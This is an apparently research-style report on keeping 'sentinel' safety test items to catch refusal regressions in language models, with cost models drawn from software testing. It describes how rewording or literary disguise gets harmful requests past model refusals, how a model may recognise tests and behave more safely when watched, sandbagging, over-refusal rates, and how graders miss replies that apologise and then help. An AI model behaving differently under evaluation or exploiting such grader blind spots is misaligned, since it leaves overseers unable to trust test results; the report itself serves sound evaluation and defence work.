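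Fonseca Rivera and colleagues identify hosted models by comparing their responses with stored responses from known models. They collected responses again from 16 hosted models, using 500 items selected in advance for each. Items that every model passes would add almost nothing to this comparison, which relies on differences between models. The comparison also can't show whether a substitute is dangerous. A provider could replace a model with one that behaves equally safely, or make a small change that leaves nearly every response the same but removes one kind of refusal.

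Sentinel items test the safety of a service, whichever model is behind it. Suppose a provider sends 10% of requests to a substitute that fails 30% of the sentinel items, while the advertised model fails 0.3%. The overall failure rate is then about 3.3%, and a 200-item test that raises an alarm at four or more failures would detect the problem 89% of the time. If the substitute fails only 5% of the items, the chance of detection drops to 7%. Sentinel items can therefore detect a much less safe substitute, but they are a poor way to check whether a provider is secretly substituting models.

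Partial substitution also makes a failure easy to dismiss. A tester who reruns a failed item to see whether it fails again will reach the advertised model nine times in ten, and the item will then usually pass. For hosted models, testers should record failures that don't recur and count them towards the total.

Silent changes also come without a release date, so the customer has to run the tests on a schedule. With daily runs, the four-failure rule would give about one false alarm a year for an unchanged model.

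### Who could test the derivatives

The original developer has the most suitable test items and the original model's results, but it doesn't control what others do with the weights. Meta had no part in DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Llama 3.3 and had little reason to test the result. The maker of a derivative knows when it has changed the model and could test it before release, but might not publish the results. Even Z.ai, a large listed company, reported no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI.

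A public hub for sharing model weights is in the best position to test many derivatives because it receives the files. It could run the same short test set on each upload and publish the result beside the original model's. This would probably catch accidental damage like that in R1-70B, but the results wouldn't cover the effects of any system prompt, filter or tools that a company later adds.

Government institutes are unlikely to test many modified models. CAISI's published assessments cover a few prominent releases, and for GLM-5.2 it tested no versions with the refusals removed. It also keeps its cyber and biology test requests private, which prevents developers from training on them but stops anyone else from using them. An institute could help more by running a private test set for others and returning only the score, or by giving the items to model hubs that agree not to publish them.

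The company that deploys the model has the strongest reason to run the items itself. Only that company knows the exact weights, compression, system prompt and filter its customers will get, and it must deal with the consequences if the model fails. It needs only a small set of plain requests that its previous model always refused, and that model's results. If the developer or the hub supplied both, even a small company could run the test before switching to a modified model and repeat it whenever any part of the service changed.

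## How a fixed item can keep passing after the behaviour has changed

A company that runs a sentinel set before switching models will usually see every item pass. The strongest objection to sentinel items is that this result may be weak evidence that the model is still safe, even though a failure is strong evidence of a regression. A set can miss some regressions by chance, and adding items makes that less likely. But a model that has regressed can still pass a set of any size if it learned the published wording, if the requests are unusually blunt, if it recognises a test, or if the grader overlooks the failures.

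### Published wording in the training data

Published test prompts circulate on the web, so developers can train on them deliberately or by accident. A model might then refuse a published prompt because its training data included that prompt followed by a refusal, but still comply when a user rewords the request.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench rely on loaded phrases, such as "without getting caught", that people with bad intentions rarely write. They removed these phrases, kept the harmful aim, and tested both versions on ten models. On average, the share of requests that succeeded rose from 3.86% to 87.54% for AdvBench and from 10.55% to 79.10% for HarmBench. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) similarly reports that the words alone tend to reveal the label in public safety datasets.

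This is good evidence that refusal depends heavily on wording, but weak evidence that models memorised the prompts. The rewrites did far more than remove memorised wording, so a model that had never seen AdvBench might have failed them too. Golchin and Wetter also work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that could benefit from demand for new test sets.

To tell whether a model has memorised the requests or is relying on their obvious wording, a tester would need a third version of each one, newly written but just as plain as the original.

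| Published wording | New wording, equally plain | Disguised wording | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Complies | Complies | The model learned the published sentences |
| Refuses | Refuses | Complies | The model relies on obvious signs of harm |
| Complies | Complies | Complies | The model has lost the refusal |

Golchin and Wetter compared only the published and disguised versions, so their results fit either of the first two rows.

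Their study also found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts are nearly identical to another prompt in the set, and over 11% are almost exact copies. A model that had learned to refuse a few dozen of these prompts could probably refuse many of the others without having learned anything general about the requests.

Published items have still caught real losses. AdvBench, one of the best-known sets, exposed the damage in Kadadekar's nine compressed models, and plain HarmBench requests exposed failures in DeepSeek-R1. If those models had memorised any of the prompts, it didn't protect them. A clean pass deserves less trust when the developer of a new release has just added the published prompts to its safety training, because the model may have been trained on the exact sentences in the test.

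### Requests that are too blunt

Anthropic has tested whether blunt prompts hide weaknesses in its own models. For the Opus 4.6 system card, it generated 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts in each of 14 policy areas, then rewrote them to be harder. It made the harmful requests less explicit, for example by removing the mention of sex work from a request about trafficking, and added academic framing or elaborate justifications to the harmless ones.

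The less explicit requests lowered Opus 4.6's harmless response rate by only about half a percentage point, while the harder harmless requests raised Sonnet 4.5's over-refusal rate from 0.09% to 8.50%. The original test covered seven languages and the harder one only English, so the English results Anthropic published for the original test allow a closer comparison.

| Model | Harmless response rate, original requests | Harmless response rate, less explicit requests | Over-refusal, original requests | Over-refusal, harder requests |
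|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 99.11% | 99.18% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Opus 4.5 | 99.48% | 99.28% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60% | 98.40% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 99.00% | 98.62% | 0.04% | 6.01% |

In English, Opus 4.6's apparent decline on harmful requests disappears, and the other three models lose at most 0.4 points. The comparison still isn't exact, because only the original test included high-yield explosives.

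Of the four models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 refused the original harmless requests least often but the harder ones most often. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a long justification as an attempt to look legitimate. In one case, it declined to tell a medical student which symptoms suggest chemical exposure, while Opus 4.6 answered. A sentinel set with only simple harmless questions would have missed this fault.

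Disguising harmful requests more heavily has a much larger effect on models' responses. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) rewrote harmful prompts from *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, in literary and scholarly styles. Across 31 models, the original prompts produced unsafe responses 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%. Anthropic's models did better than any other developer's, but they still gave unsafe responses to 16.73% of the rewritten prompts, about 14 percentage points more than to the originals.

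Anthropic's much smaller effect came from milder rewriting, and the two tests also used different models and graders. Galisai and colleagues mainly used three language models as judges. A rewritten prompt may also lose some of its harmful aim, in which case answering it isn't a real failure. These problems could change the exact figures, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from 4% to 55%.

A model could therefore become much easier to fool with disguised requests while still refusing every plain one. Models that are better at refusing plain requests do tend to be better at refusing disguised ones. The factor analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark in the same group as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, but it can't show whether this pattern holds among models that all refuse the plain requests.

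A defender of sentinel items can answer that they were never meant to measure how well a model resists disguised requests. Testers can track that separately as an ordinary score, although it takes many more items. A tester would need about 400 independent rewritten prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe responses from 17% to 25%. A sentinel set of 50 plain requests, with an alarm at two failures, would detect a rise from 0.3% to 8.3% about 93% of the time.

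The disguised score can't replace the plain items either, since attacks nearly hid the gap between DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

### Models that recognise a test

A capable model may notice that a prompt looks like a test and behave more carefully than it would with a real user. Sentinel items are probably easy to recognise, since few people state a criminal purpose in one sentence with no other context.

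Suppose a new model complies with 5% of plain harmful requests in ordinary use, but recognises 80% of the sentinel prompts as tests and refuses all of those. Its failure rate on the set is 1%. If the set has 200 items and four or more failures trigger an alarm, the chance of detecting the problem is 14%, compared with 99% if the model recognised none of the prompts as tests.

Anthropic looked for an effect of this kind in Opus 4.6. Its researchers recorded the model's internal activations on pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other suggesting normal use, and took the difference as a signal of test awareness. They then suppressed several versions of this signal while an automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour. As a control, they suppressed signals derived in the same way from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving and one about a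 train leaving.

Suppressing one of the signals made Opus 4.6 mention testing less often and misbehave moderately more. The largest increases were in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. With that signal suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 normally did, though less often than Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing the others had much smaller effects, and separate tests of blackmail, sabotage, deception and sycophancy showed almost no change.

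Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.6 may be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in real use than its tests suggest. It says the model may also recognise misuse partly by checking whether a situation is a test. If so, suppressing the signal would weaken a safeguard that also works with real users. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right. Nor can we estimate how many sentinel passes depend on test awareness, because the experiment didn't use single plain requests.

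Suppression was also incomplete. In the blackmail test, the model almost stopped mentioning that it might be in a test, but a tool for interpreting its activations still found frequent signs of awareness. So testers can't assume that a model is unaware of a test just because it doesn't mention one.

Later research hasn't settled how common the problem is. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat recent findings about test awareness as specific to each experiment's conditions. They ask researchers to state those conditions, the number of cases and the scoring rules.

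Comparing new ability estimates with older ones offers little help on a ceiling item, because the model already passes and extra caution can't raise its score. In the sandbagging experiment, this comparison exposed most of the uniformly cautious models.

The objection about test awareness is weakest for accidental damage. The compressed and fine-tuned models in the earlier experiments failed many obvious test prompts, so any awareness they had didn't hide the damage. The objection is stronger for a capable new release. Testers can then put the same plain request into a realistic setting, with the product's real system prompt and some ordinary conversation before it. If the model refuses the bare prompt but complies in the realistic setting, its pass on the bare prompt was misleading, although the added context could have caused the change even if the model hadn't recognised the test.

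### Graders that miss a new kind of failure

A regression can also change the form of a harmful reply. An older model that failed might have begun with "Sure", while a new one might apologise, decline and then give the instructions anyway. Phrase matching would pass the second reply.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured how often graders make mistakes. They attacked two older Llama models with the 520 AdvBench requests. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 responses by hand, 48 as harmful and 992 as not harmful. The table gives the errors of four of the eight graders they tested.

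| Grader | Harmful replies missed (of 48) | Harmless replies flagged (of 992) |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

The HarmBench classifier missed 44% of the harmful replies. If it missed the same share of failures on a sentinel set, a model that fails 3% of the time would appear to fail 1.7% of the time. With 200 items and an alarm at four failures, the chance of detection would fall from 85% to 44%, ignoring false flags.

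The errors were also concentrated in certain subjects. OpenAI Moderation flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. It has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 replies it missed were responses to misinformation requests. It could therefore miss a regression on such requests almost entirely, however many sentinel items covered them.

The cut-off on a grading scale also affects whether an item passes. When a language model graded the same replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave a failure rate of 4.6%, in line with the human labels, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Qi, Zeng and colleagues counted only 5s in their fine-tuning experiments, so they may have missed cases where a damaged model gave partial help.

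These exact error rates may not apply to ordinary sentinel items, because attacks can produce odd replies that are harder to grade. Also, one person assigned all the labels, and another reviewer might judge harm differently.

Replacing phrase matching with a trained classifier doesn't fully solve the problem of apologetic but harmful replies. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added a refusal sentence to replies that people had labelled harmful, without changing the rest. WildGuard, a widely used classifier, had caught 67% of the original replies. When "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" was added to the start of each reply, WildGuard missed more than half of those it had caught before. Adding unrelated sentences, such as one about the capital of France, had almost no effect.

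Feng and colleagues traced the likely cause to WildGuard's training data. It contained 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled harmless, so the classifier had no examples of a refusal followed by harmful help. Two classifiers trained on more varied safe replies made this mistake far less often. Among the nine classifiers tested, smaller ones were generally easier to mislead than larger ones from the same family, so a tester who picks a small classifier to save money may miss more replies that refuse and then give harmful help.

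Phrase matching can also cause false alarms. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models to explain why a request was harmful without first stating a refusal. These models stayed about as safe as models trained to do both, but a test that looks for refusal phrases could mark their explanations as failures.

Language models used as judges sometimes miss harmful replies and sometimes flag harmless ones. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a judge missed 26 harmful replies in a sample of 270. The published figures imply that about 194 of the 270 were harmful, so the judge missed roughly 13% of the harmful replies. In *SARSteer* (2025), which tested models that take audio input, a judge missed three of 186 harmful replies but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 harmless ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and continued with harmless material, such as prevention advice.

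A larger audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), includes 6,642 human labels, but only for replies that one automated judge had labelled harmful. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them. The audit therefore shows how much a judge can overstate the success of attacks, but not how many harmful replies it missed.

Testers can catch most grader errors by running several graders and reading every reply that any of them flags. In Wan and colleagues' data, at least one of the eight graders flagged 122 of the 1,040 replies. One of those graders, Llama Guard, missed only three of the 48 harmful replies, so the 122 include at least 45 of them. For a sentinel set, a person would normally have only a few flagged replies to read. Reading a random sample of the unflagged replies would also help catch failures that every grader misses.

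### Changing the test without losing the record

Each remedy for these problems affects how well testers can compare new results with old ones.

Private items, such as CAISI's, are harder for developers to train on, and comparisons over time remain valid as long as nobody changes the items. But the provider of a hosted model still receives every prompt, and keeping items private doesn't prevent the problems caused by blunt requests, test awareness or grader errors.

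AILuminate's design can reveal whether a model has learned the practice material. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, one for developers to practise on and a confidential one for official results, so the two sets should be equally difficult. If a model failed 60 practice prompts and 180 official ones, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the tester should suspect that the developer had trained the model on the practice set.

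MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. If these come from the same pool, average scores should stay comparable apart from sampling error. But a new prompt has no earlier results, so when a model fails it, the tester can't tell whether earlier models would have passed.

Fresh paraphrases of a fixed request have the same drawback. Suppose the previous release passed all 200 original wordings and the new release fails five of 200 new ones. The new release may be worse, or the new wordings may be harder. If the previous release is still available, the tester can find out by running it on the new wordings. It is safer to keep some original wordings unchanged and run new ones beside them, though this takes more test runs. The unchanged items keep results comparable with earlier releases, and a model that passes them but fails equally plain paraphrases has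 probably learned the original wording.

Pairing a harmful request with a similar harmless one shows whether a model refuses because of the subject or because of the harm. *OR-Bench* (2024) uses a language model to turn harmful prompts into harmless ones that look suspicious. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) builds each harmful and harmless pair around a shared subject. If a model refuses both requests in a pair, passing the harmful item is weak evidence that it recognised the harm.

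Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models with better results on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench generally did worse on the hard version of OR-Bench, which is why it matters to pair test items with harmless requests. Adding these requests leaves the old record intact, but the combined score for each pair starts a new record. The tester can extend the new record to older models only by running them on the harmless requests.

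Regrading old transcripts helps distinguish a change in the grader from a change in the model. Suppose the previous release had no failures under phrase matching, and the new release has five under a better grader. The tester can apply the better grader to the previous release's stored replies. If about five of those replies also fail, the model probably hasn't changed. If none fail, the new failures are much stronger evidence of a regression.

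Regrading needs no access to the old model, so it is especially useful for hosted models that providers have withdrawn. It works only if testers have saved the full replies, including any tool calls, rather than just the scores. They also need to fix the version of the grader, since a hosted grading model can also change without notice. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend the same discipline for evaluations generally, with a fixed panel of model versions that researchers test repeatedly.

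## What keeping the items costs and when it pays

Software companies have long had a similar problem. Their test suites contain huge numbers of tests that almost always pass, and engineers have measured what happens when they delete those tests, skip them or run them less often.

### What software engineers have measured

A software regression test checks that a code change hasn't broken something that used to work. Test suites grow with the program, so engineers look for tests they can delete. One approach, minimisation, keeps a smaller set of tests that exercises the same parts of the program as the full suite.

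Rothermel, Harrold and colleagues (1998), in *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Minimization on the Fault Detection*, compared full and minimised test suites of various sizes for several programs, using versions with deliberately planted faults. They found that minimisation could severely reduce a suite's ability to reveal faults, whereas a previous study had found little loss. Two tests can run the same code with different inputs, and only one of the inputs may expose the fault. Later results have been mixed, with some suites for Java programs shrinking a lot but still detecting nearly as many faults. A safety test shortened to reproduce a ranking carries a similar risk.

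Herzig, Greiler and colleagues (2015), in *The Art of Testing Less without Sacrificing Quality*, put prices on this choice at Microsoft. Their system, THEO, uses a test's past results to estimate two costs before each run:

cost of running = machine time + (chance of a false alarm × cost of inspecting it)

cost of skipping = chance of finding a defect × cost per engineer per hour × hours of delay × engineers affected

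THEO skips a test if skipping it is cheaper than running it. Machine time cost Microsoft $0.03 a minute, and inspecting a failed test cost $9.60 on average. An undetected defect cost $4.20 per hour for each engineer it affected.

For example, running a ten-minute test that gives a false alarm 4% of the time costs about $0.68. Suppose the test finds a defect once in 100 runs, and a missed defect would affect 50 engineers for a day. The expected cost of skipping the test is about $50, so THEO runs it. If the test has never found a defect, THEO calculates the cost of skipping it as zero and skips it.

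That estimate of zero is unreliable for the same reason as a difficulty estimate based on a perfect record. THEO can start skipping a test after 50 runs, and 50 runs without a defect are compatible with a defect rate as high as 5.8%. At that rate, skipping the test in the example would cost about $290.

Herzig and colleagues limit the danger by never removing a test completely. In products with several code branches, THEO skips a test on one branch only if the same test will run on the same change before it reaches the main version. Office has a single branch, so every test there has to run at least every third day. Skipping a test can therefore delay finding a defect but shouldn't let the defect reach customers.

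The team estimated the effect by replaying more than 37 million past test runs from three products.

| | Windows | Office | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs skipped | 40.6% | 34.9% | 50.4% |
| Defects found late | 0.2% | 8.7% | 13.4% |
| Saving on machine time | $1.57 million | $77,000 | $20,000 |
| Saving on false alarms | $62,000 | $105,000 | $2.34 million |
| Extra cost of late defects | $12,000 | $75,000 | $310,000 |
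| Net saving | $1.62 million | $106,000 | $2.05 million |

These savings are simulated and don't account for any change in how engineers would have worked. They show that the largest cost can differ between products. Windows would have saved mainly machine time, while Dynamics, whose tests finished much faster, would have saved mainly the time engineers spent on false alarms.

Most tests at Google never fail. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) examined a month of results for about 5.56 million test targets, each a test or a group of tests that runs as a unit. About 91% passed at least once and never failed. Another 115,160 both passed and failed, but 46,694 of these were flaky, meaning they could pass or fail on the same code. The other 68,466, or 1.23% of all targets, had detected a developer breaking or fixing something.

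Google ran 150 million tests on an average day and still couldn't test every code change separately, so Memon and colleagues proposed running tests less often if they almost never fail. They didn't propose deleting those tests, and one month without a failure would be weak grounds for doing so.

Facebook uses machine learning to predict which tests are worth running for each code change. Machalica and colleagues trained the system on a large record of past test results. In use, it halved the infrastructure cost of testing code changes while still reporting over 95% of individual test failures and over 99.9% of faulty changes. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) discusses their work as a forerunner of its own method.

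The second percentage is higher because a faulty change often fails several tests, and engineers need to see only one failure to know that something is wrong. So engineers can easily do without a test if other tests fail at the same time, and the same is true of sentinel items.

### Where models differ from software

Software engineers usually treat an inconsistent result as a fault in the test, which they call flaky. Google (2016) reported that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree, and according to a Google presentation, flaky tests caused 84% of changes from pass to fail. An engineer who reruns a failed test and sees it pass can often ignore the failure. But a model that helps with a forbidden request once in 100 attempts has a real fault, even though a rerun will nearly always pass.

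For products that need consistent behaviour, Anthropic recommends measuring pass^k, the chance that a model passes all of k attempts at a task. If a model passes an item 99% of the time, pass^k is 95% for five attempts but only 37% for 100. A company with many users should care about the 100-attempt figure.

A larger difference is that engineers can trace a code change to the tests it might affect. Google's system lists those tests by following the recorded dependencies between files, and Memon and colleagues found that tests more than ten steps away from the changed code hardly ever broke. Nobody has a similar way to trace a change in a model's weights to the test items it might affect. The earlier experiments found that training on everyday instructions could weaken refusals, so a tester can't safely skip the refusal items even when the new training data has nothing to do with safety.

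Developers also have too few releases to learn which items are likely to fail. Memon and colleagues had more than 500,000 code changes from a single month, whereas a developer may release a handful of models a year. Even with plenty of data, past failures are a poor guide to sentinel items, because a sentinel item is useful only when it newly fails. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) points out that selecting tests by how often they have failed is effective but can't identify tests that newly fail.

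The software results are still a good reason to run always-passing tests less often where each run is expensive, with a full run before release. But neither Microsoft nor Google saved money by permanently dropping tests that had never failed, so the results give little support for deleting sentinel items.

### What a sentinel set costs

Generating the responses is the cheapest part of keeping chat items. If a tester runs 500 items five times each and the model writes 500 tokens per response, the total is 1.25 million tokens, which cost $25 at $20 per million. The requests are short enough that their cost can be ignored.

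Grading adds to the cost. Anthropic describes code-based graders as fast and cheap, language models as more expensive, and people as expensive and slow. Phrase matching is the cheapest method, but it often makes mistakes on refusals, so the budget below assumes a language model does the grading. It also assumes that staff time costs $100 an hour and that the set lasts for ten releases. All the inputs are illustrative.

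| Cost per release | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Running the items | 1.25 million output tokens at $20 per million | $25 |
| Automatic grading | 1,500 tokens read and 100 written per response, at $4 and $20 per million | $20 |
| Reading flagged responses | 1% of responses, six minutes each | $250 |
| Setting up and checking the run | Two hours | $200 |
| Investigating false alarms | 40 hours, once in 20 releases | $200 |
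| Revising items | Eight hours | $800 |
| Writing the items | Ten minutes each, spread over ten releases | $833 |
| Total | | $2,328 |

Staff time makes up 98% of the total. Halving the number of runs would save about $22 on running and grading, less than the cost of 15 minutes of staff time. A tester who wants to save money on chat items should start with graders that give fewer false flags and items that need less revision.

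Revision takes so long partly because policies change. OpenAI's switch from outright refusals to safe-completions, for example, would have forced a tester to review every item labelled "must refuse". Faults in the test itself also take time to find. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for agents. An Anthropic researcher then found overly rigid grading, ambiguous instructions and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. After the team fixed these problems and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

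Anthropic found that upkeep worked best when a dedicated team owned the testing software and subject experts and product teams wrote most of the tasks. A small company may have no such team, and its items could go out of date without anyone noticing.

If false alarms happen on one release in 20, they cost an average of $200 per release. The badly chosen agent items described earlier would raise a false alarm on 97% of releases, bringing the average to nearly $3,900. Staff might also learn to ignore the alarms and then miss real failures.

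Keeping the items private costs money too. The tester has to restrict access, keep the prompts out of training data, and replace any that leak. Privacy also makes it harder to share the work of writing and maintaining the items with other companies. The table doesn't include these costs, which depend on how many people need access to the items.

The budget includes about 23 staff hours per release. If the same people would otherwise write harder tests, the developer misses whatever those tests would have found. A full set of passes can also make other work seem less urgent. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence if they don't match real use, and sentinel items are unlike most real requests.

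### Why agent tasks change the budget

An agent may call the model dozens of times in one run, and each time the model rereads the growing record of the task. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions, and adds 1,500 tokens at each step, of which the model writes 500. Over the run, the model reads about 800,000 tokens and writes 15,000. At the prices in the table, one run costs about $3.50, around 350 times as much as one chat response. A discount for text that the provider has already processed would reduce the cost.

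Running 50 such tasks five times each would cost about $880 per release. The initial check that all current models pass, with ten runs of each item on each of six models, would cost about $300 for 500 chat items and about $10,500 for 50 agent tasks. The tester would need to repeat the agent-task check after a major change to the harness.

Building agent tasks also takes longer than writing chat items. At a day's work per task, building 50 tasks would cost $40,000, or $4,000 per release over ten releases. If the tester checks the tasks at the start and after two changes of harness, the model runs also cost about $4,000 per release. Staff time is most of the cost for chat items, but for agent tasks, running the model can cost as much as staff time.

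Anthropic also advises starting each agent run in a clean environment, because leftover files or low memory can make several runs fail together. A tester who shares one environment across runs to save money may get a cluster of failures that looks like a regression.

### When the cost is worth paying

A sentinel set pays for itself if:

p × s × L > C

Here p is the chance per release of a regression in the behaviour the items cover, and s is the chance that these items catch such a regression and nothing else would. L is the loss avoided by catching it, and C is the full cost of the set per release. The left side is the average loss the set prevents per release.

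The two cases below use the $2,328 budget for C. All the other inputs are assumptions.

| | Company fine-tuning an open-weight model | Large developer with many other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a regression (p) | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that only these items catch it (s) | 20% | 2% |
| Loss avoided (L) | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Average loss prevented | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost (C) | $2,328 | $2,328 |
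| Result | Keep the set | Shrink or drop the set |

The smaller company benefits more from the set even though each regression would cost it only a tenth as much. Fine-tuning makes a regression more likely, and the company has few other safety tests that might catch one. The large developer should keep the set only if s is above about 4.7%, or if it expects a larger loss.

The large developer could also keep just 50 of the 500 items, which would cut the cost to about $590. Writing, revising and reading would take a tenth of the time, but setting up the run and investigating alarms would cost the same. If s fell only from 2% to 1.5%, the smaller set would prevent an average loss of $750 and pay for itself. If s fell in proportion to the number of items, to 0.2%, the set would prevent an average loss of only $100 and would not be worth keeping.

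A small set probably remains mostly as useful for detecting severe, widespread damage, but not for detecting narrow regressions. The large developer's other tests would usually catch severe damage anyway, so the second estimate of s may be more accurate for that company.

The loss L is difficult to set because it should include harm to people outside the company. A developer that counts only refunds, repairs and lost customers will undervalue items about child abuse or weapons. If L were $100 million in the large developer's case, the 500 items would prevent an average loss of $20,000 per release and easily pay for themselves. But L should include only the harm that earlier detection would prevent. If monitoring would reveal the problem a day after release, catching it before release avoids one day's harm and the cost of withdrawing the model.

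Past releases don't give a precise value for p either. A developer with 20 releases and no known regression could still have a true regression rate of up to 14% per release. But the developer can at least count the regressions it has found and adjust p when a release involves unusual training or compression.

### Estimating what only these items would catch

The chance s is harder to estimate than p or L because it depends on what would have happened without the sentinel items. If a sentinel item fails before release and the developer fixes the model, nobody learns whether another test or a user would have found the problem. If the sentinel items and the other tests all miss a regression, the developer may never record it.

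It helps to split s into two parts:

s = d × u

The detection rate, d, is the chance that the sentinel set catches a regression, and u is the chance that no other test catches it, given that the sentinel set does. Suppose fine-tuning has made a model comply with half of all harmful requests. Then d is almost 100%, but nearly any other safety test would also catch the regression. If u is 1%, then s, which is d × u, is also about 1%.

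Now suppose the model fails a quarter of the requests in just one category. The 200-item set with a follow-up test, described earlier, would detect this 92% of the time. If the developer's other tests miss half of such cases, s is 46%. If the developer later adds broader tests that catch four in five, s falls to about 18%. The sentinel items still detect the failure as often as before, but they prevent less than half as much loss because the other tests now catch more of the same cases. A developer should recalculate s whenever it adds or removes other tests.

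One kind of test can miss a regression that another kind catches. DeepSeek-R1's decline barely showed up in jailbreak tests, and checks of writing quality would have missed the loss of refusals in Kadadekar's compressed models. A company whose only other checks are of those kinds could reasonably assume a high u. Monitoring real use can catch almost everything that other tests catch, but as Anthropic notes, problems reach users before monitoring finds them.

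A tester can estimate s by damaging models on purpose. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020) describes a comparable practice at Facebook, where a system called Mutation Monkey introduces small faults into the code. The faulty code goes through the same tests as ordinary changes, including the predictive selection, so engineers can see which faults get through. Facebook could test hundreds to thousands of these faults a day without noticeable extra cost by submitting them outside peak hours.

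For a language model, the tester could make 40 damaged copies through fine-tuning, compression and training that removes one kind of refusal. Suppose the sentinel set detects the damage in 30 copies, and the other tests detect it in 28 of those. Only the sentinel items detected the damage in the remaining two, so the estimate of s is 2/40, or 5%.

The 95% interval for that estimate is 0.6% to 17%. For the large developer, the average loss prevented per release could therefore be anywhere from about $300 to $8,500, which could be less or more than the $2,328 cost. The estimate also depends on whether the damaged copies resemble real regressions. If all the copies were severely damaged, the other tests would look better than they are, and the value of s would be too low.

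The experiment is still useful because it shows in which categories only the sentinel items detect damage. If both unique detections came from one category, the tester could keep the items in that category and cut back elsewhere. It also shows whether there are any items that every damaged copy still passes.

### Four ways to use the items

Google runs only some of the relevant tests before developers submit a code change. According to *What Breaks Google*, it runs more comprehensive tests in batches afterward. Similarly, a model developer can run a small set of test items often and a large set before release.

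The table compares four designs for a developer that has 5,000 ceiling items in 20 categories and tests 50 internal versions and four releases a year. Each response costs 1.8 cents to run and grade, as in the earlier budget. Staff also read 1% of the responses to sentinel items, at $10 per response read.

| Design | Responses a year | Running and grading | Reading flagged responses |
|---|---|---|---|
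| Keep everything and run it every time | 270,000 | $4,860 | $27,000 |
| Ten items per category | 10,800 | $194 | $1,080 |
| Ten per category, with the full set before releases | 30,000 | $540 | $3,000 |
| A 50-item ranking test and ten sentinel items per category | 13,500 | $243 | $1,080 |

A company that trains its own models can afford to run the full set of items every time, but much of the money is spent reviewing false flags. The extra items do catch smaller regressions. Suppose a model starts to fail 2% of the requests in one category. With 250 items in that category and an alarm at five failures, the full set would detect the change 56% of the time. Ten items with an alarm at two failures would detect it only 2% of the time.

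Ten items per category are enough to catch frequent failures in a category, but they can miss small changes for years. The third design is better because running the full set before each release gives the developer another chance to find such a change. The drawback is that the developer may find it late. If an early internal version introduced the fault, the developer may have to check a dozen later versions to find the cause, though it can do this by rerunning only the failed category on stored versions.

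The developer still has to decide which changes are large enough to need the full set. The amount of new training data is a bad guide, since Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples to break a model's refusals. It is safer to run the small set after every change to the weights, the system prompt or the harness, and the full set before every public release or after switching to a new base model. A company that compresses or fine-tunes someone else's model should treat the result as a new release.

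In the fourth design, item-response selection can shorten the ranking test by 80% or more, while a separate sentinel set still covers categories in which every current model passes. The two scores should stay separate, because adding 200 near-certain passes to a 50-item ranking test would shrink the score differences between models. Most developers could combine this design with the third by adding a full run before each release.

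Shortening a safety benchmark saves a large developer little money unless the items are agent tasks. Spagliardi and colleagues estimate that running modern safety benchmarks in full takes on the order of 100,000 responses. At 500 tokens each, those would cost about $1,000 to generate, which is small for a large developer but may be too much for a volunteer who compresses models. For agent tasks at $3.50 a run, 100,000 runs would cost $350,000, so almost any tester would have to choose which items to run.

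### When to retire an item

A long series of passes is not a reason to delete a sentinel item, because the item is expected to pass when nothing is wrong. But some items become useless or misleading. The table gives one set of rules for deciding what to do.

| What the tester finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Policy now permits the request or calls for a different answer | Retire the item, or relabel it and start a new record |
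| The label or grader is wrong | Correct it and regrade stored responses |
| Earlier models also fail on repeated runs | Move the item to the ranking test |
| Only the newest model fails | Keep the item and investigate |
| Two items nearly always pass or fail together on damaged models | Keep one and put the other in reserve |
| Models that comply with similar requests still pass this one | Replace the item |
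| The exact prompt has appeared in training data | Replace it with an equally plain request |

The most dangerous mistake is to retire an item because the newest model fails it. That failure may be the regression the item was kept to catch, even though the item is no longer at ceiling. Testers should remove the item from the sentinel set only if earlier models fail it too, or if they find a fault in the item or its grader. If the developer accepts the new behaviour, it should record that decision as a change of policy.

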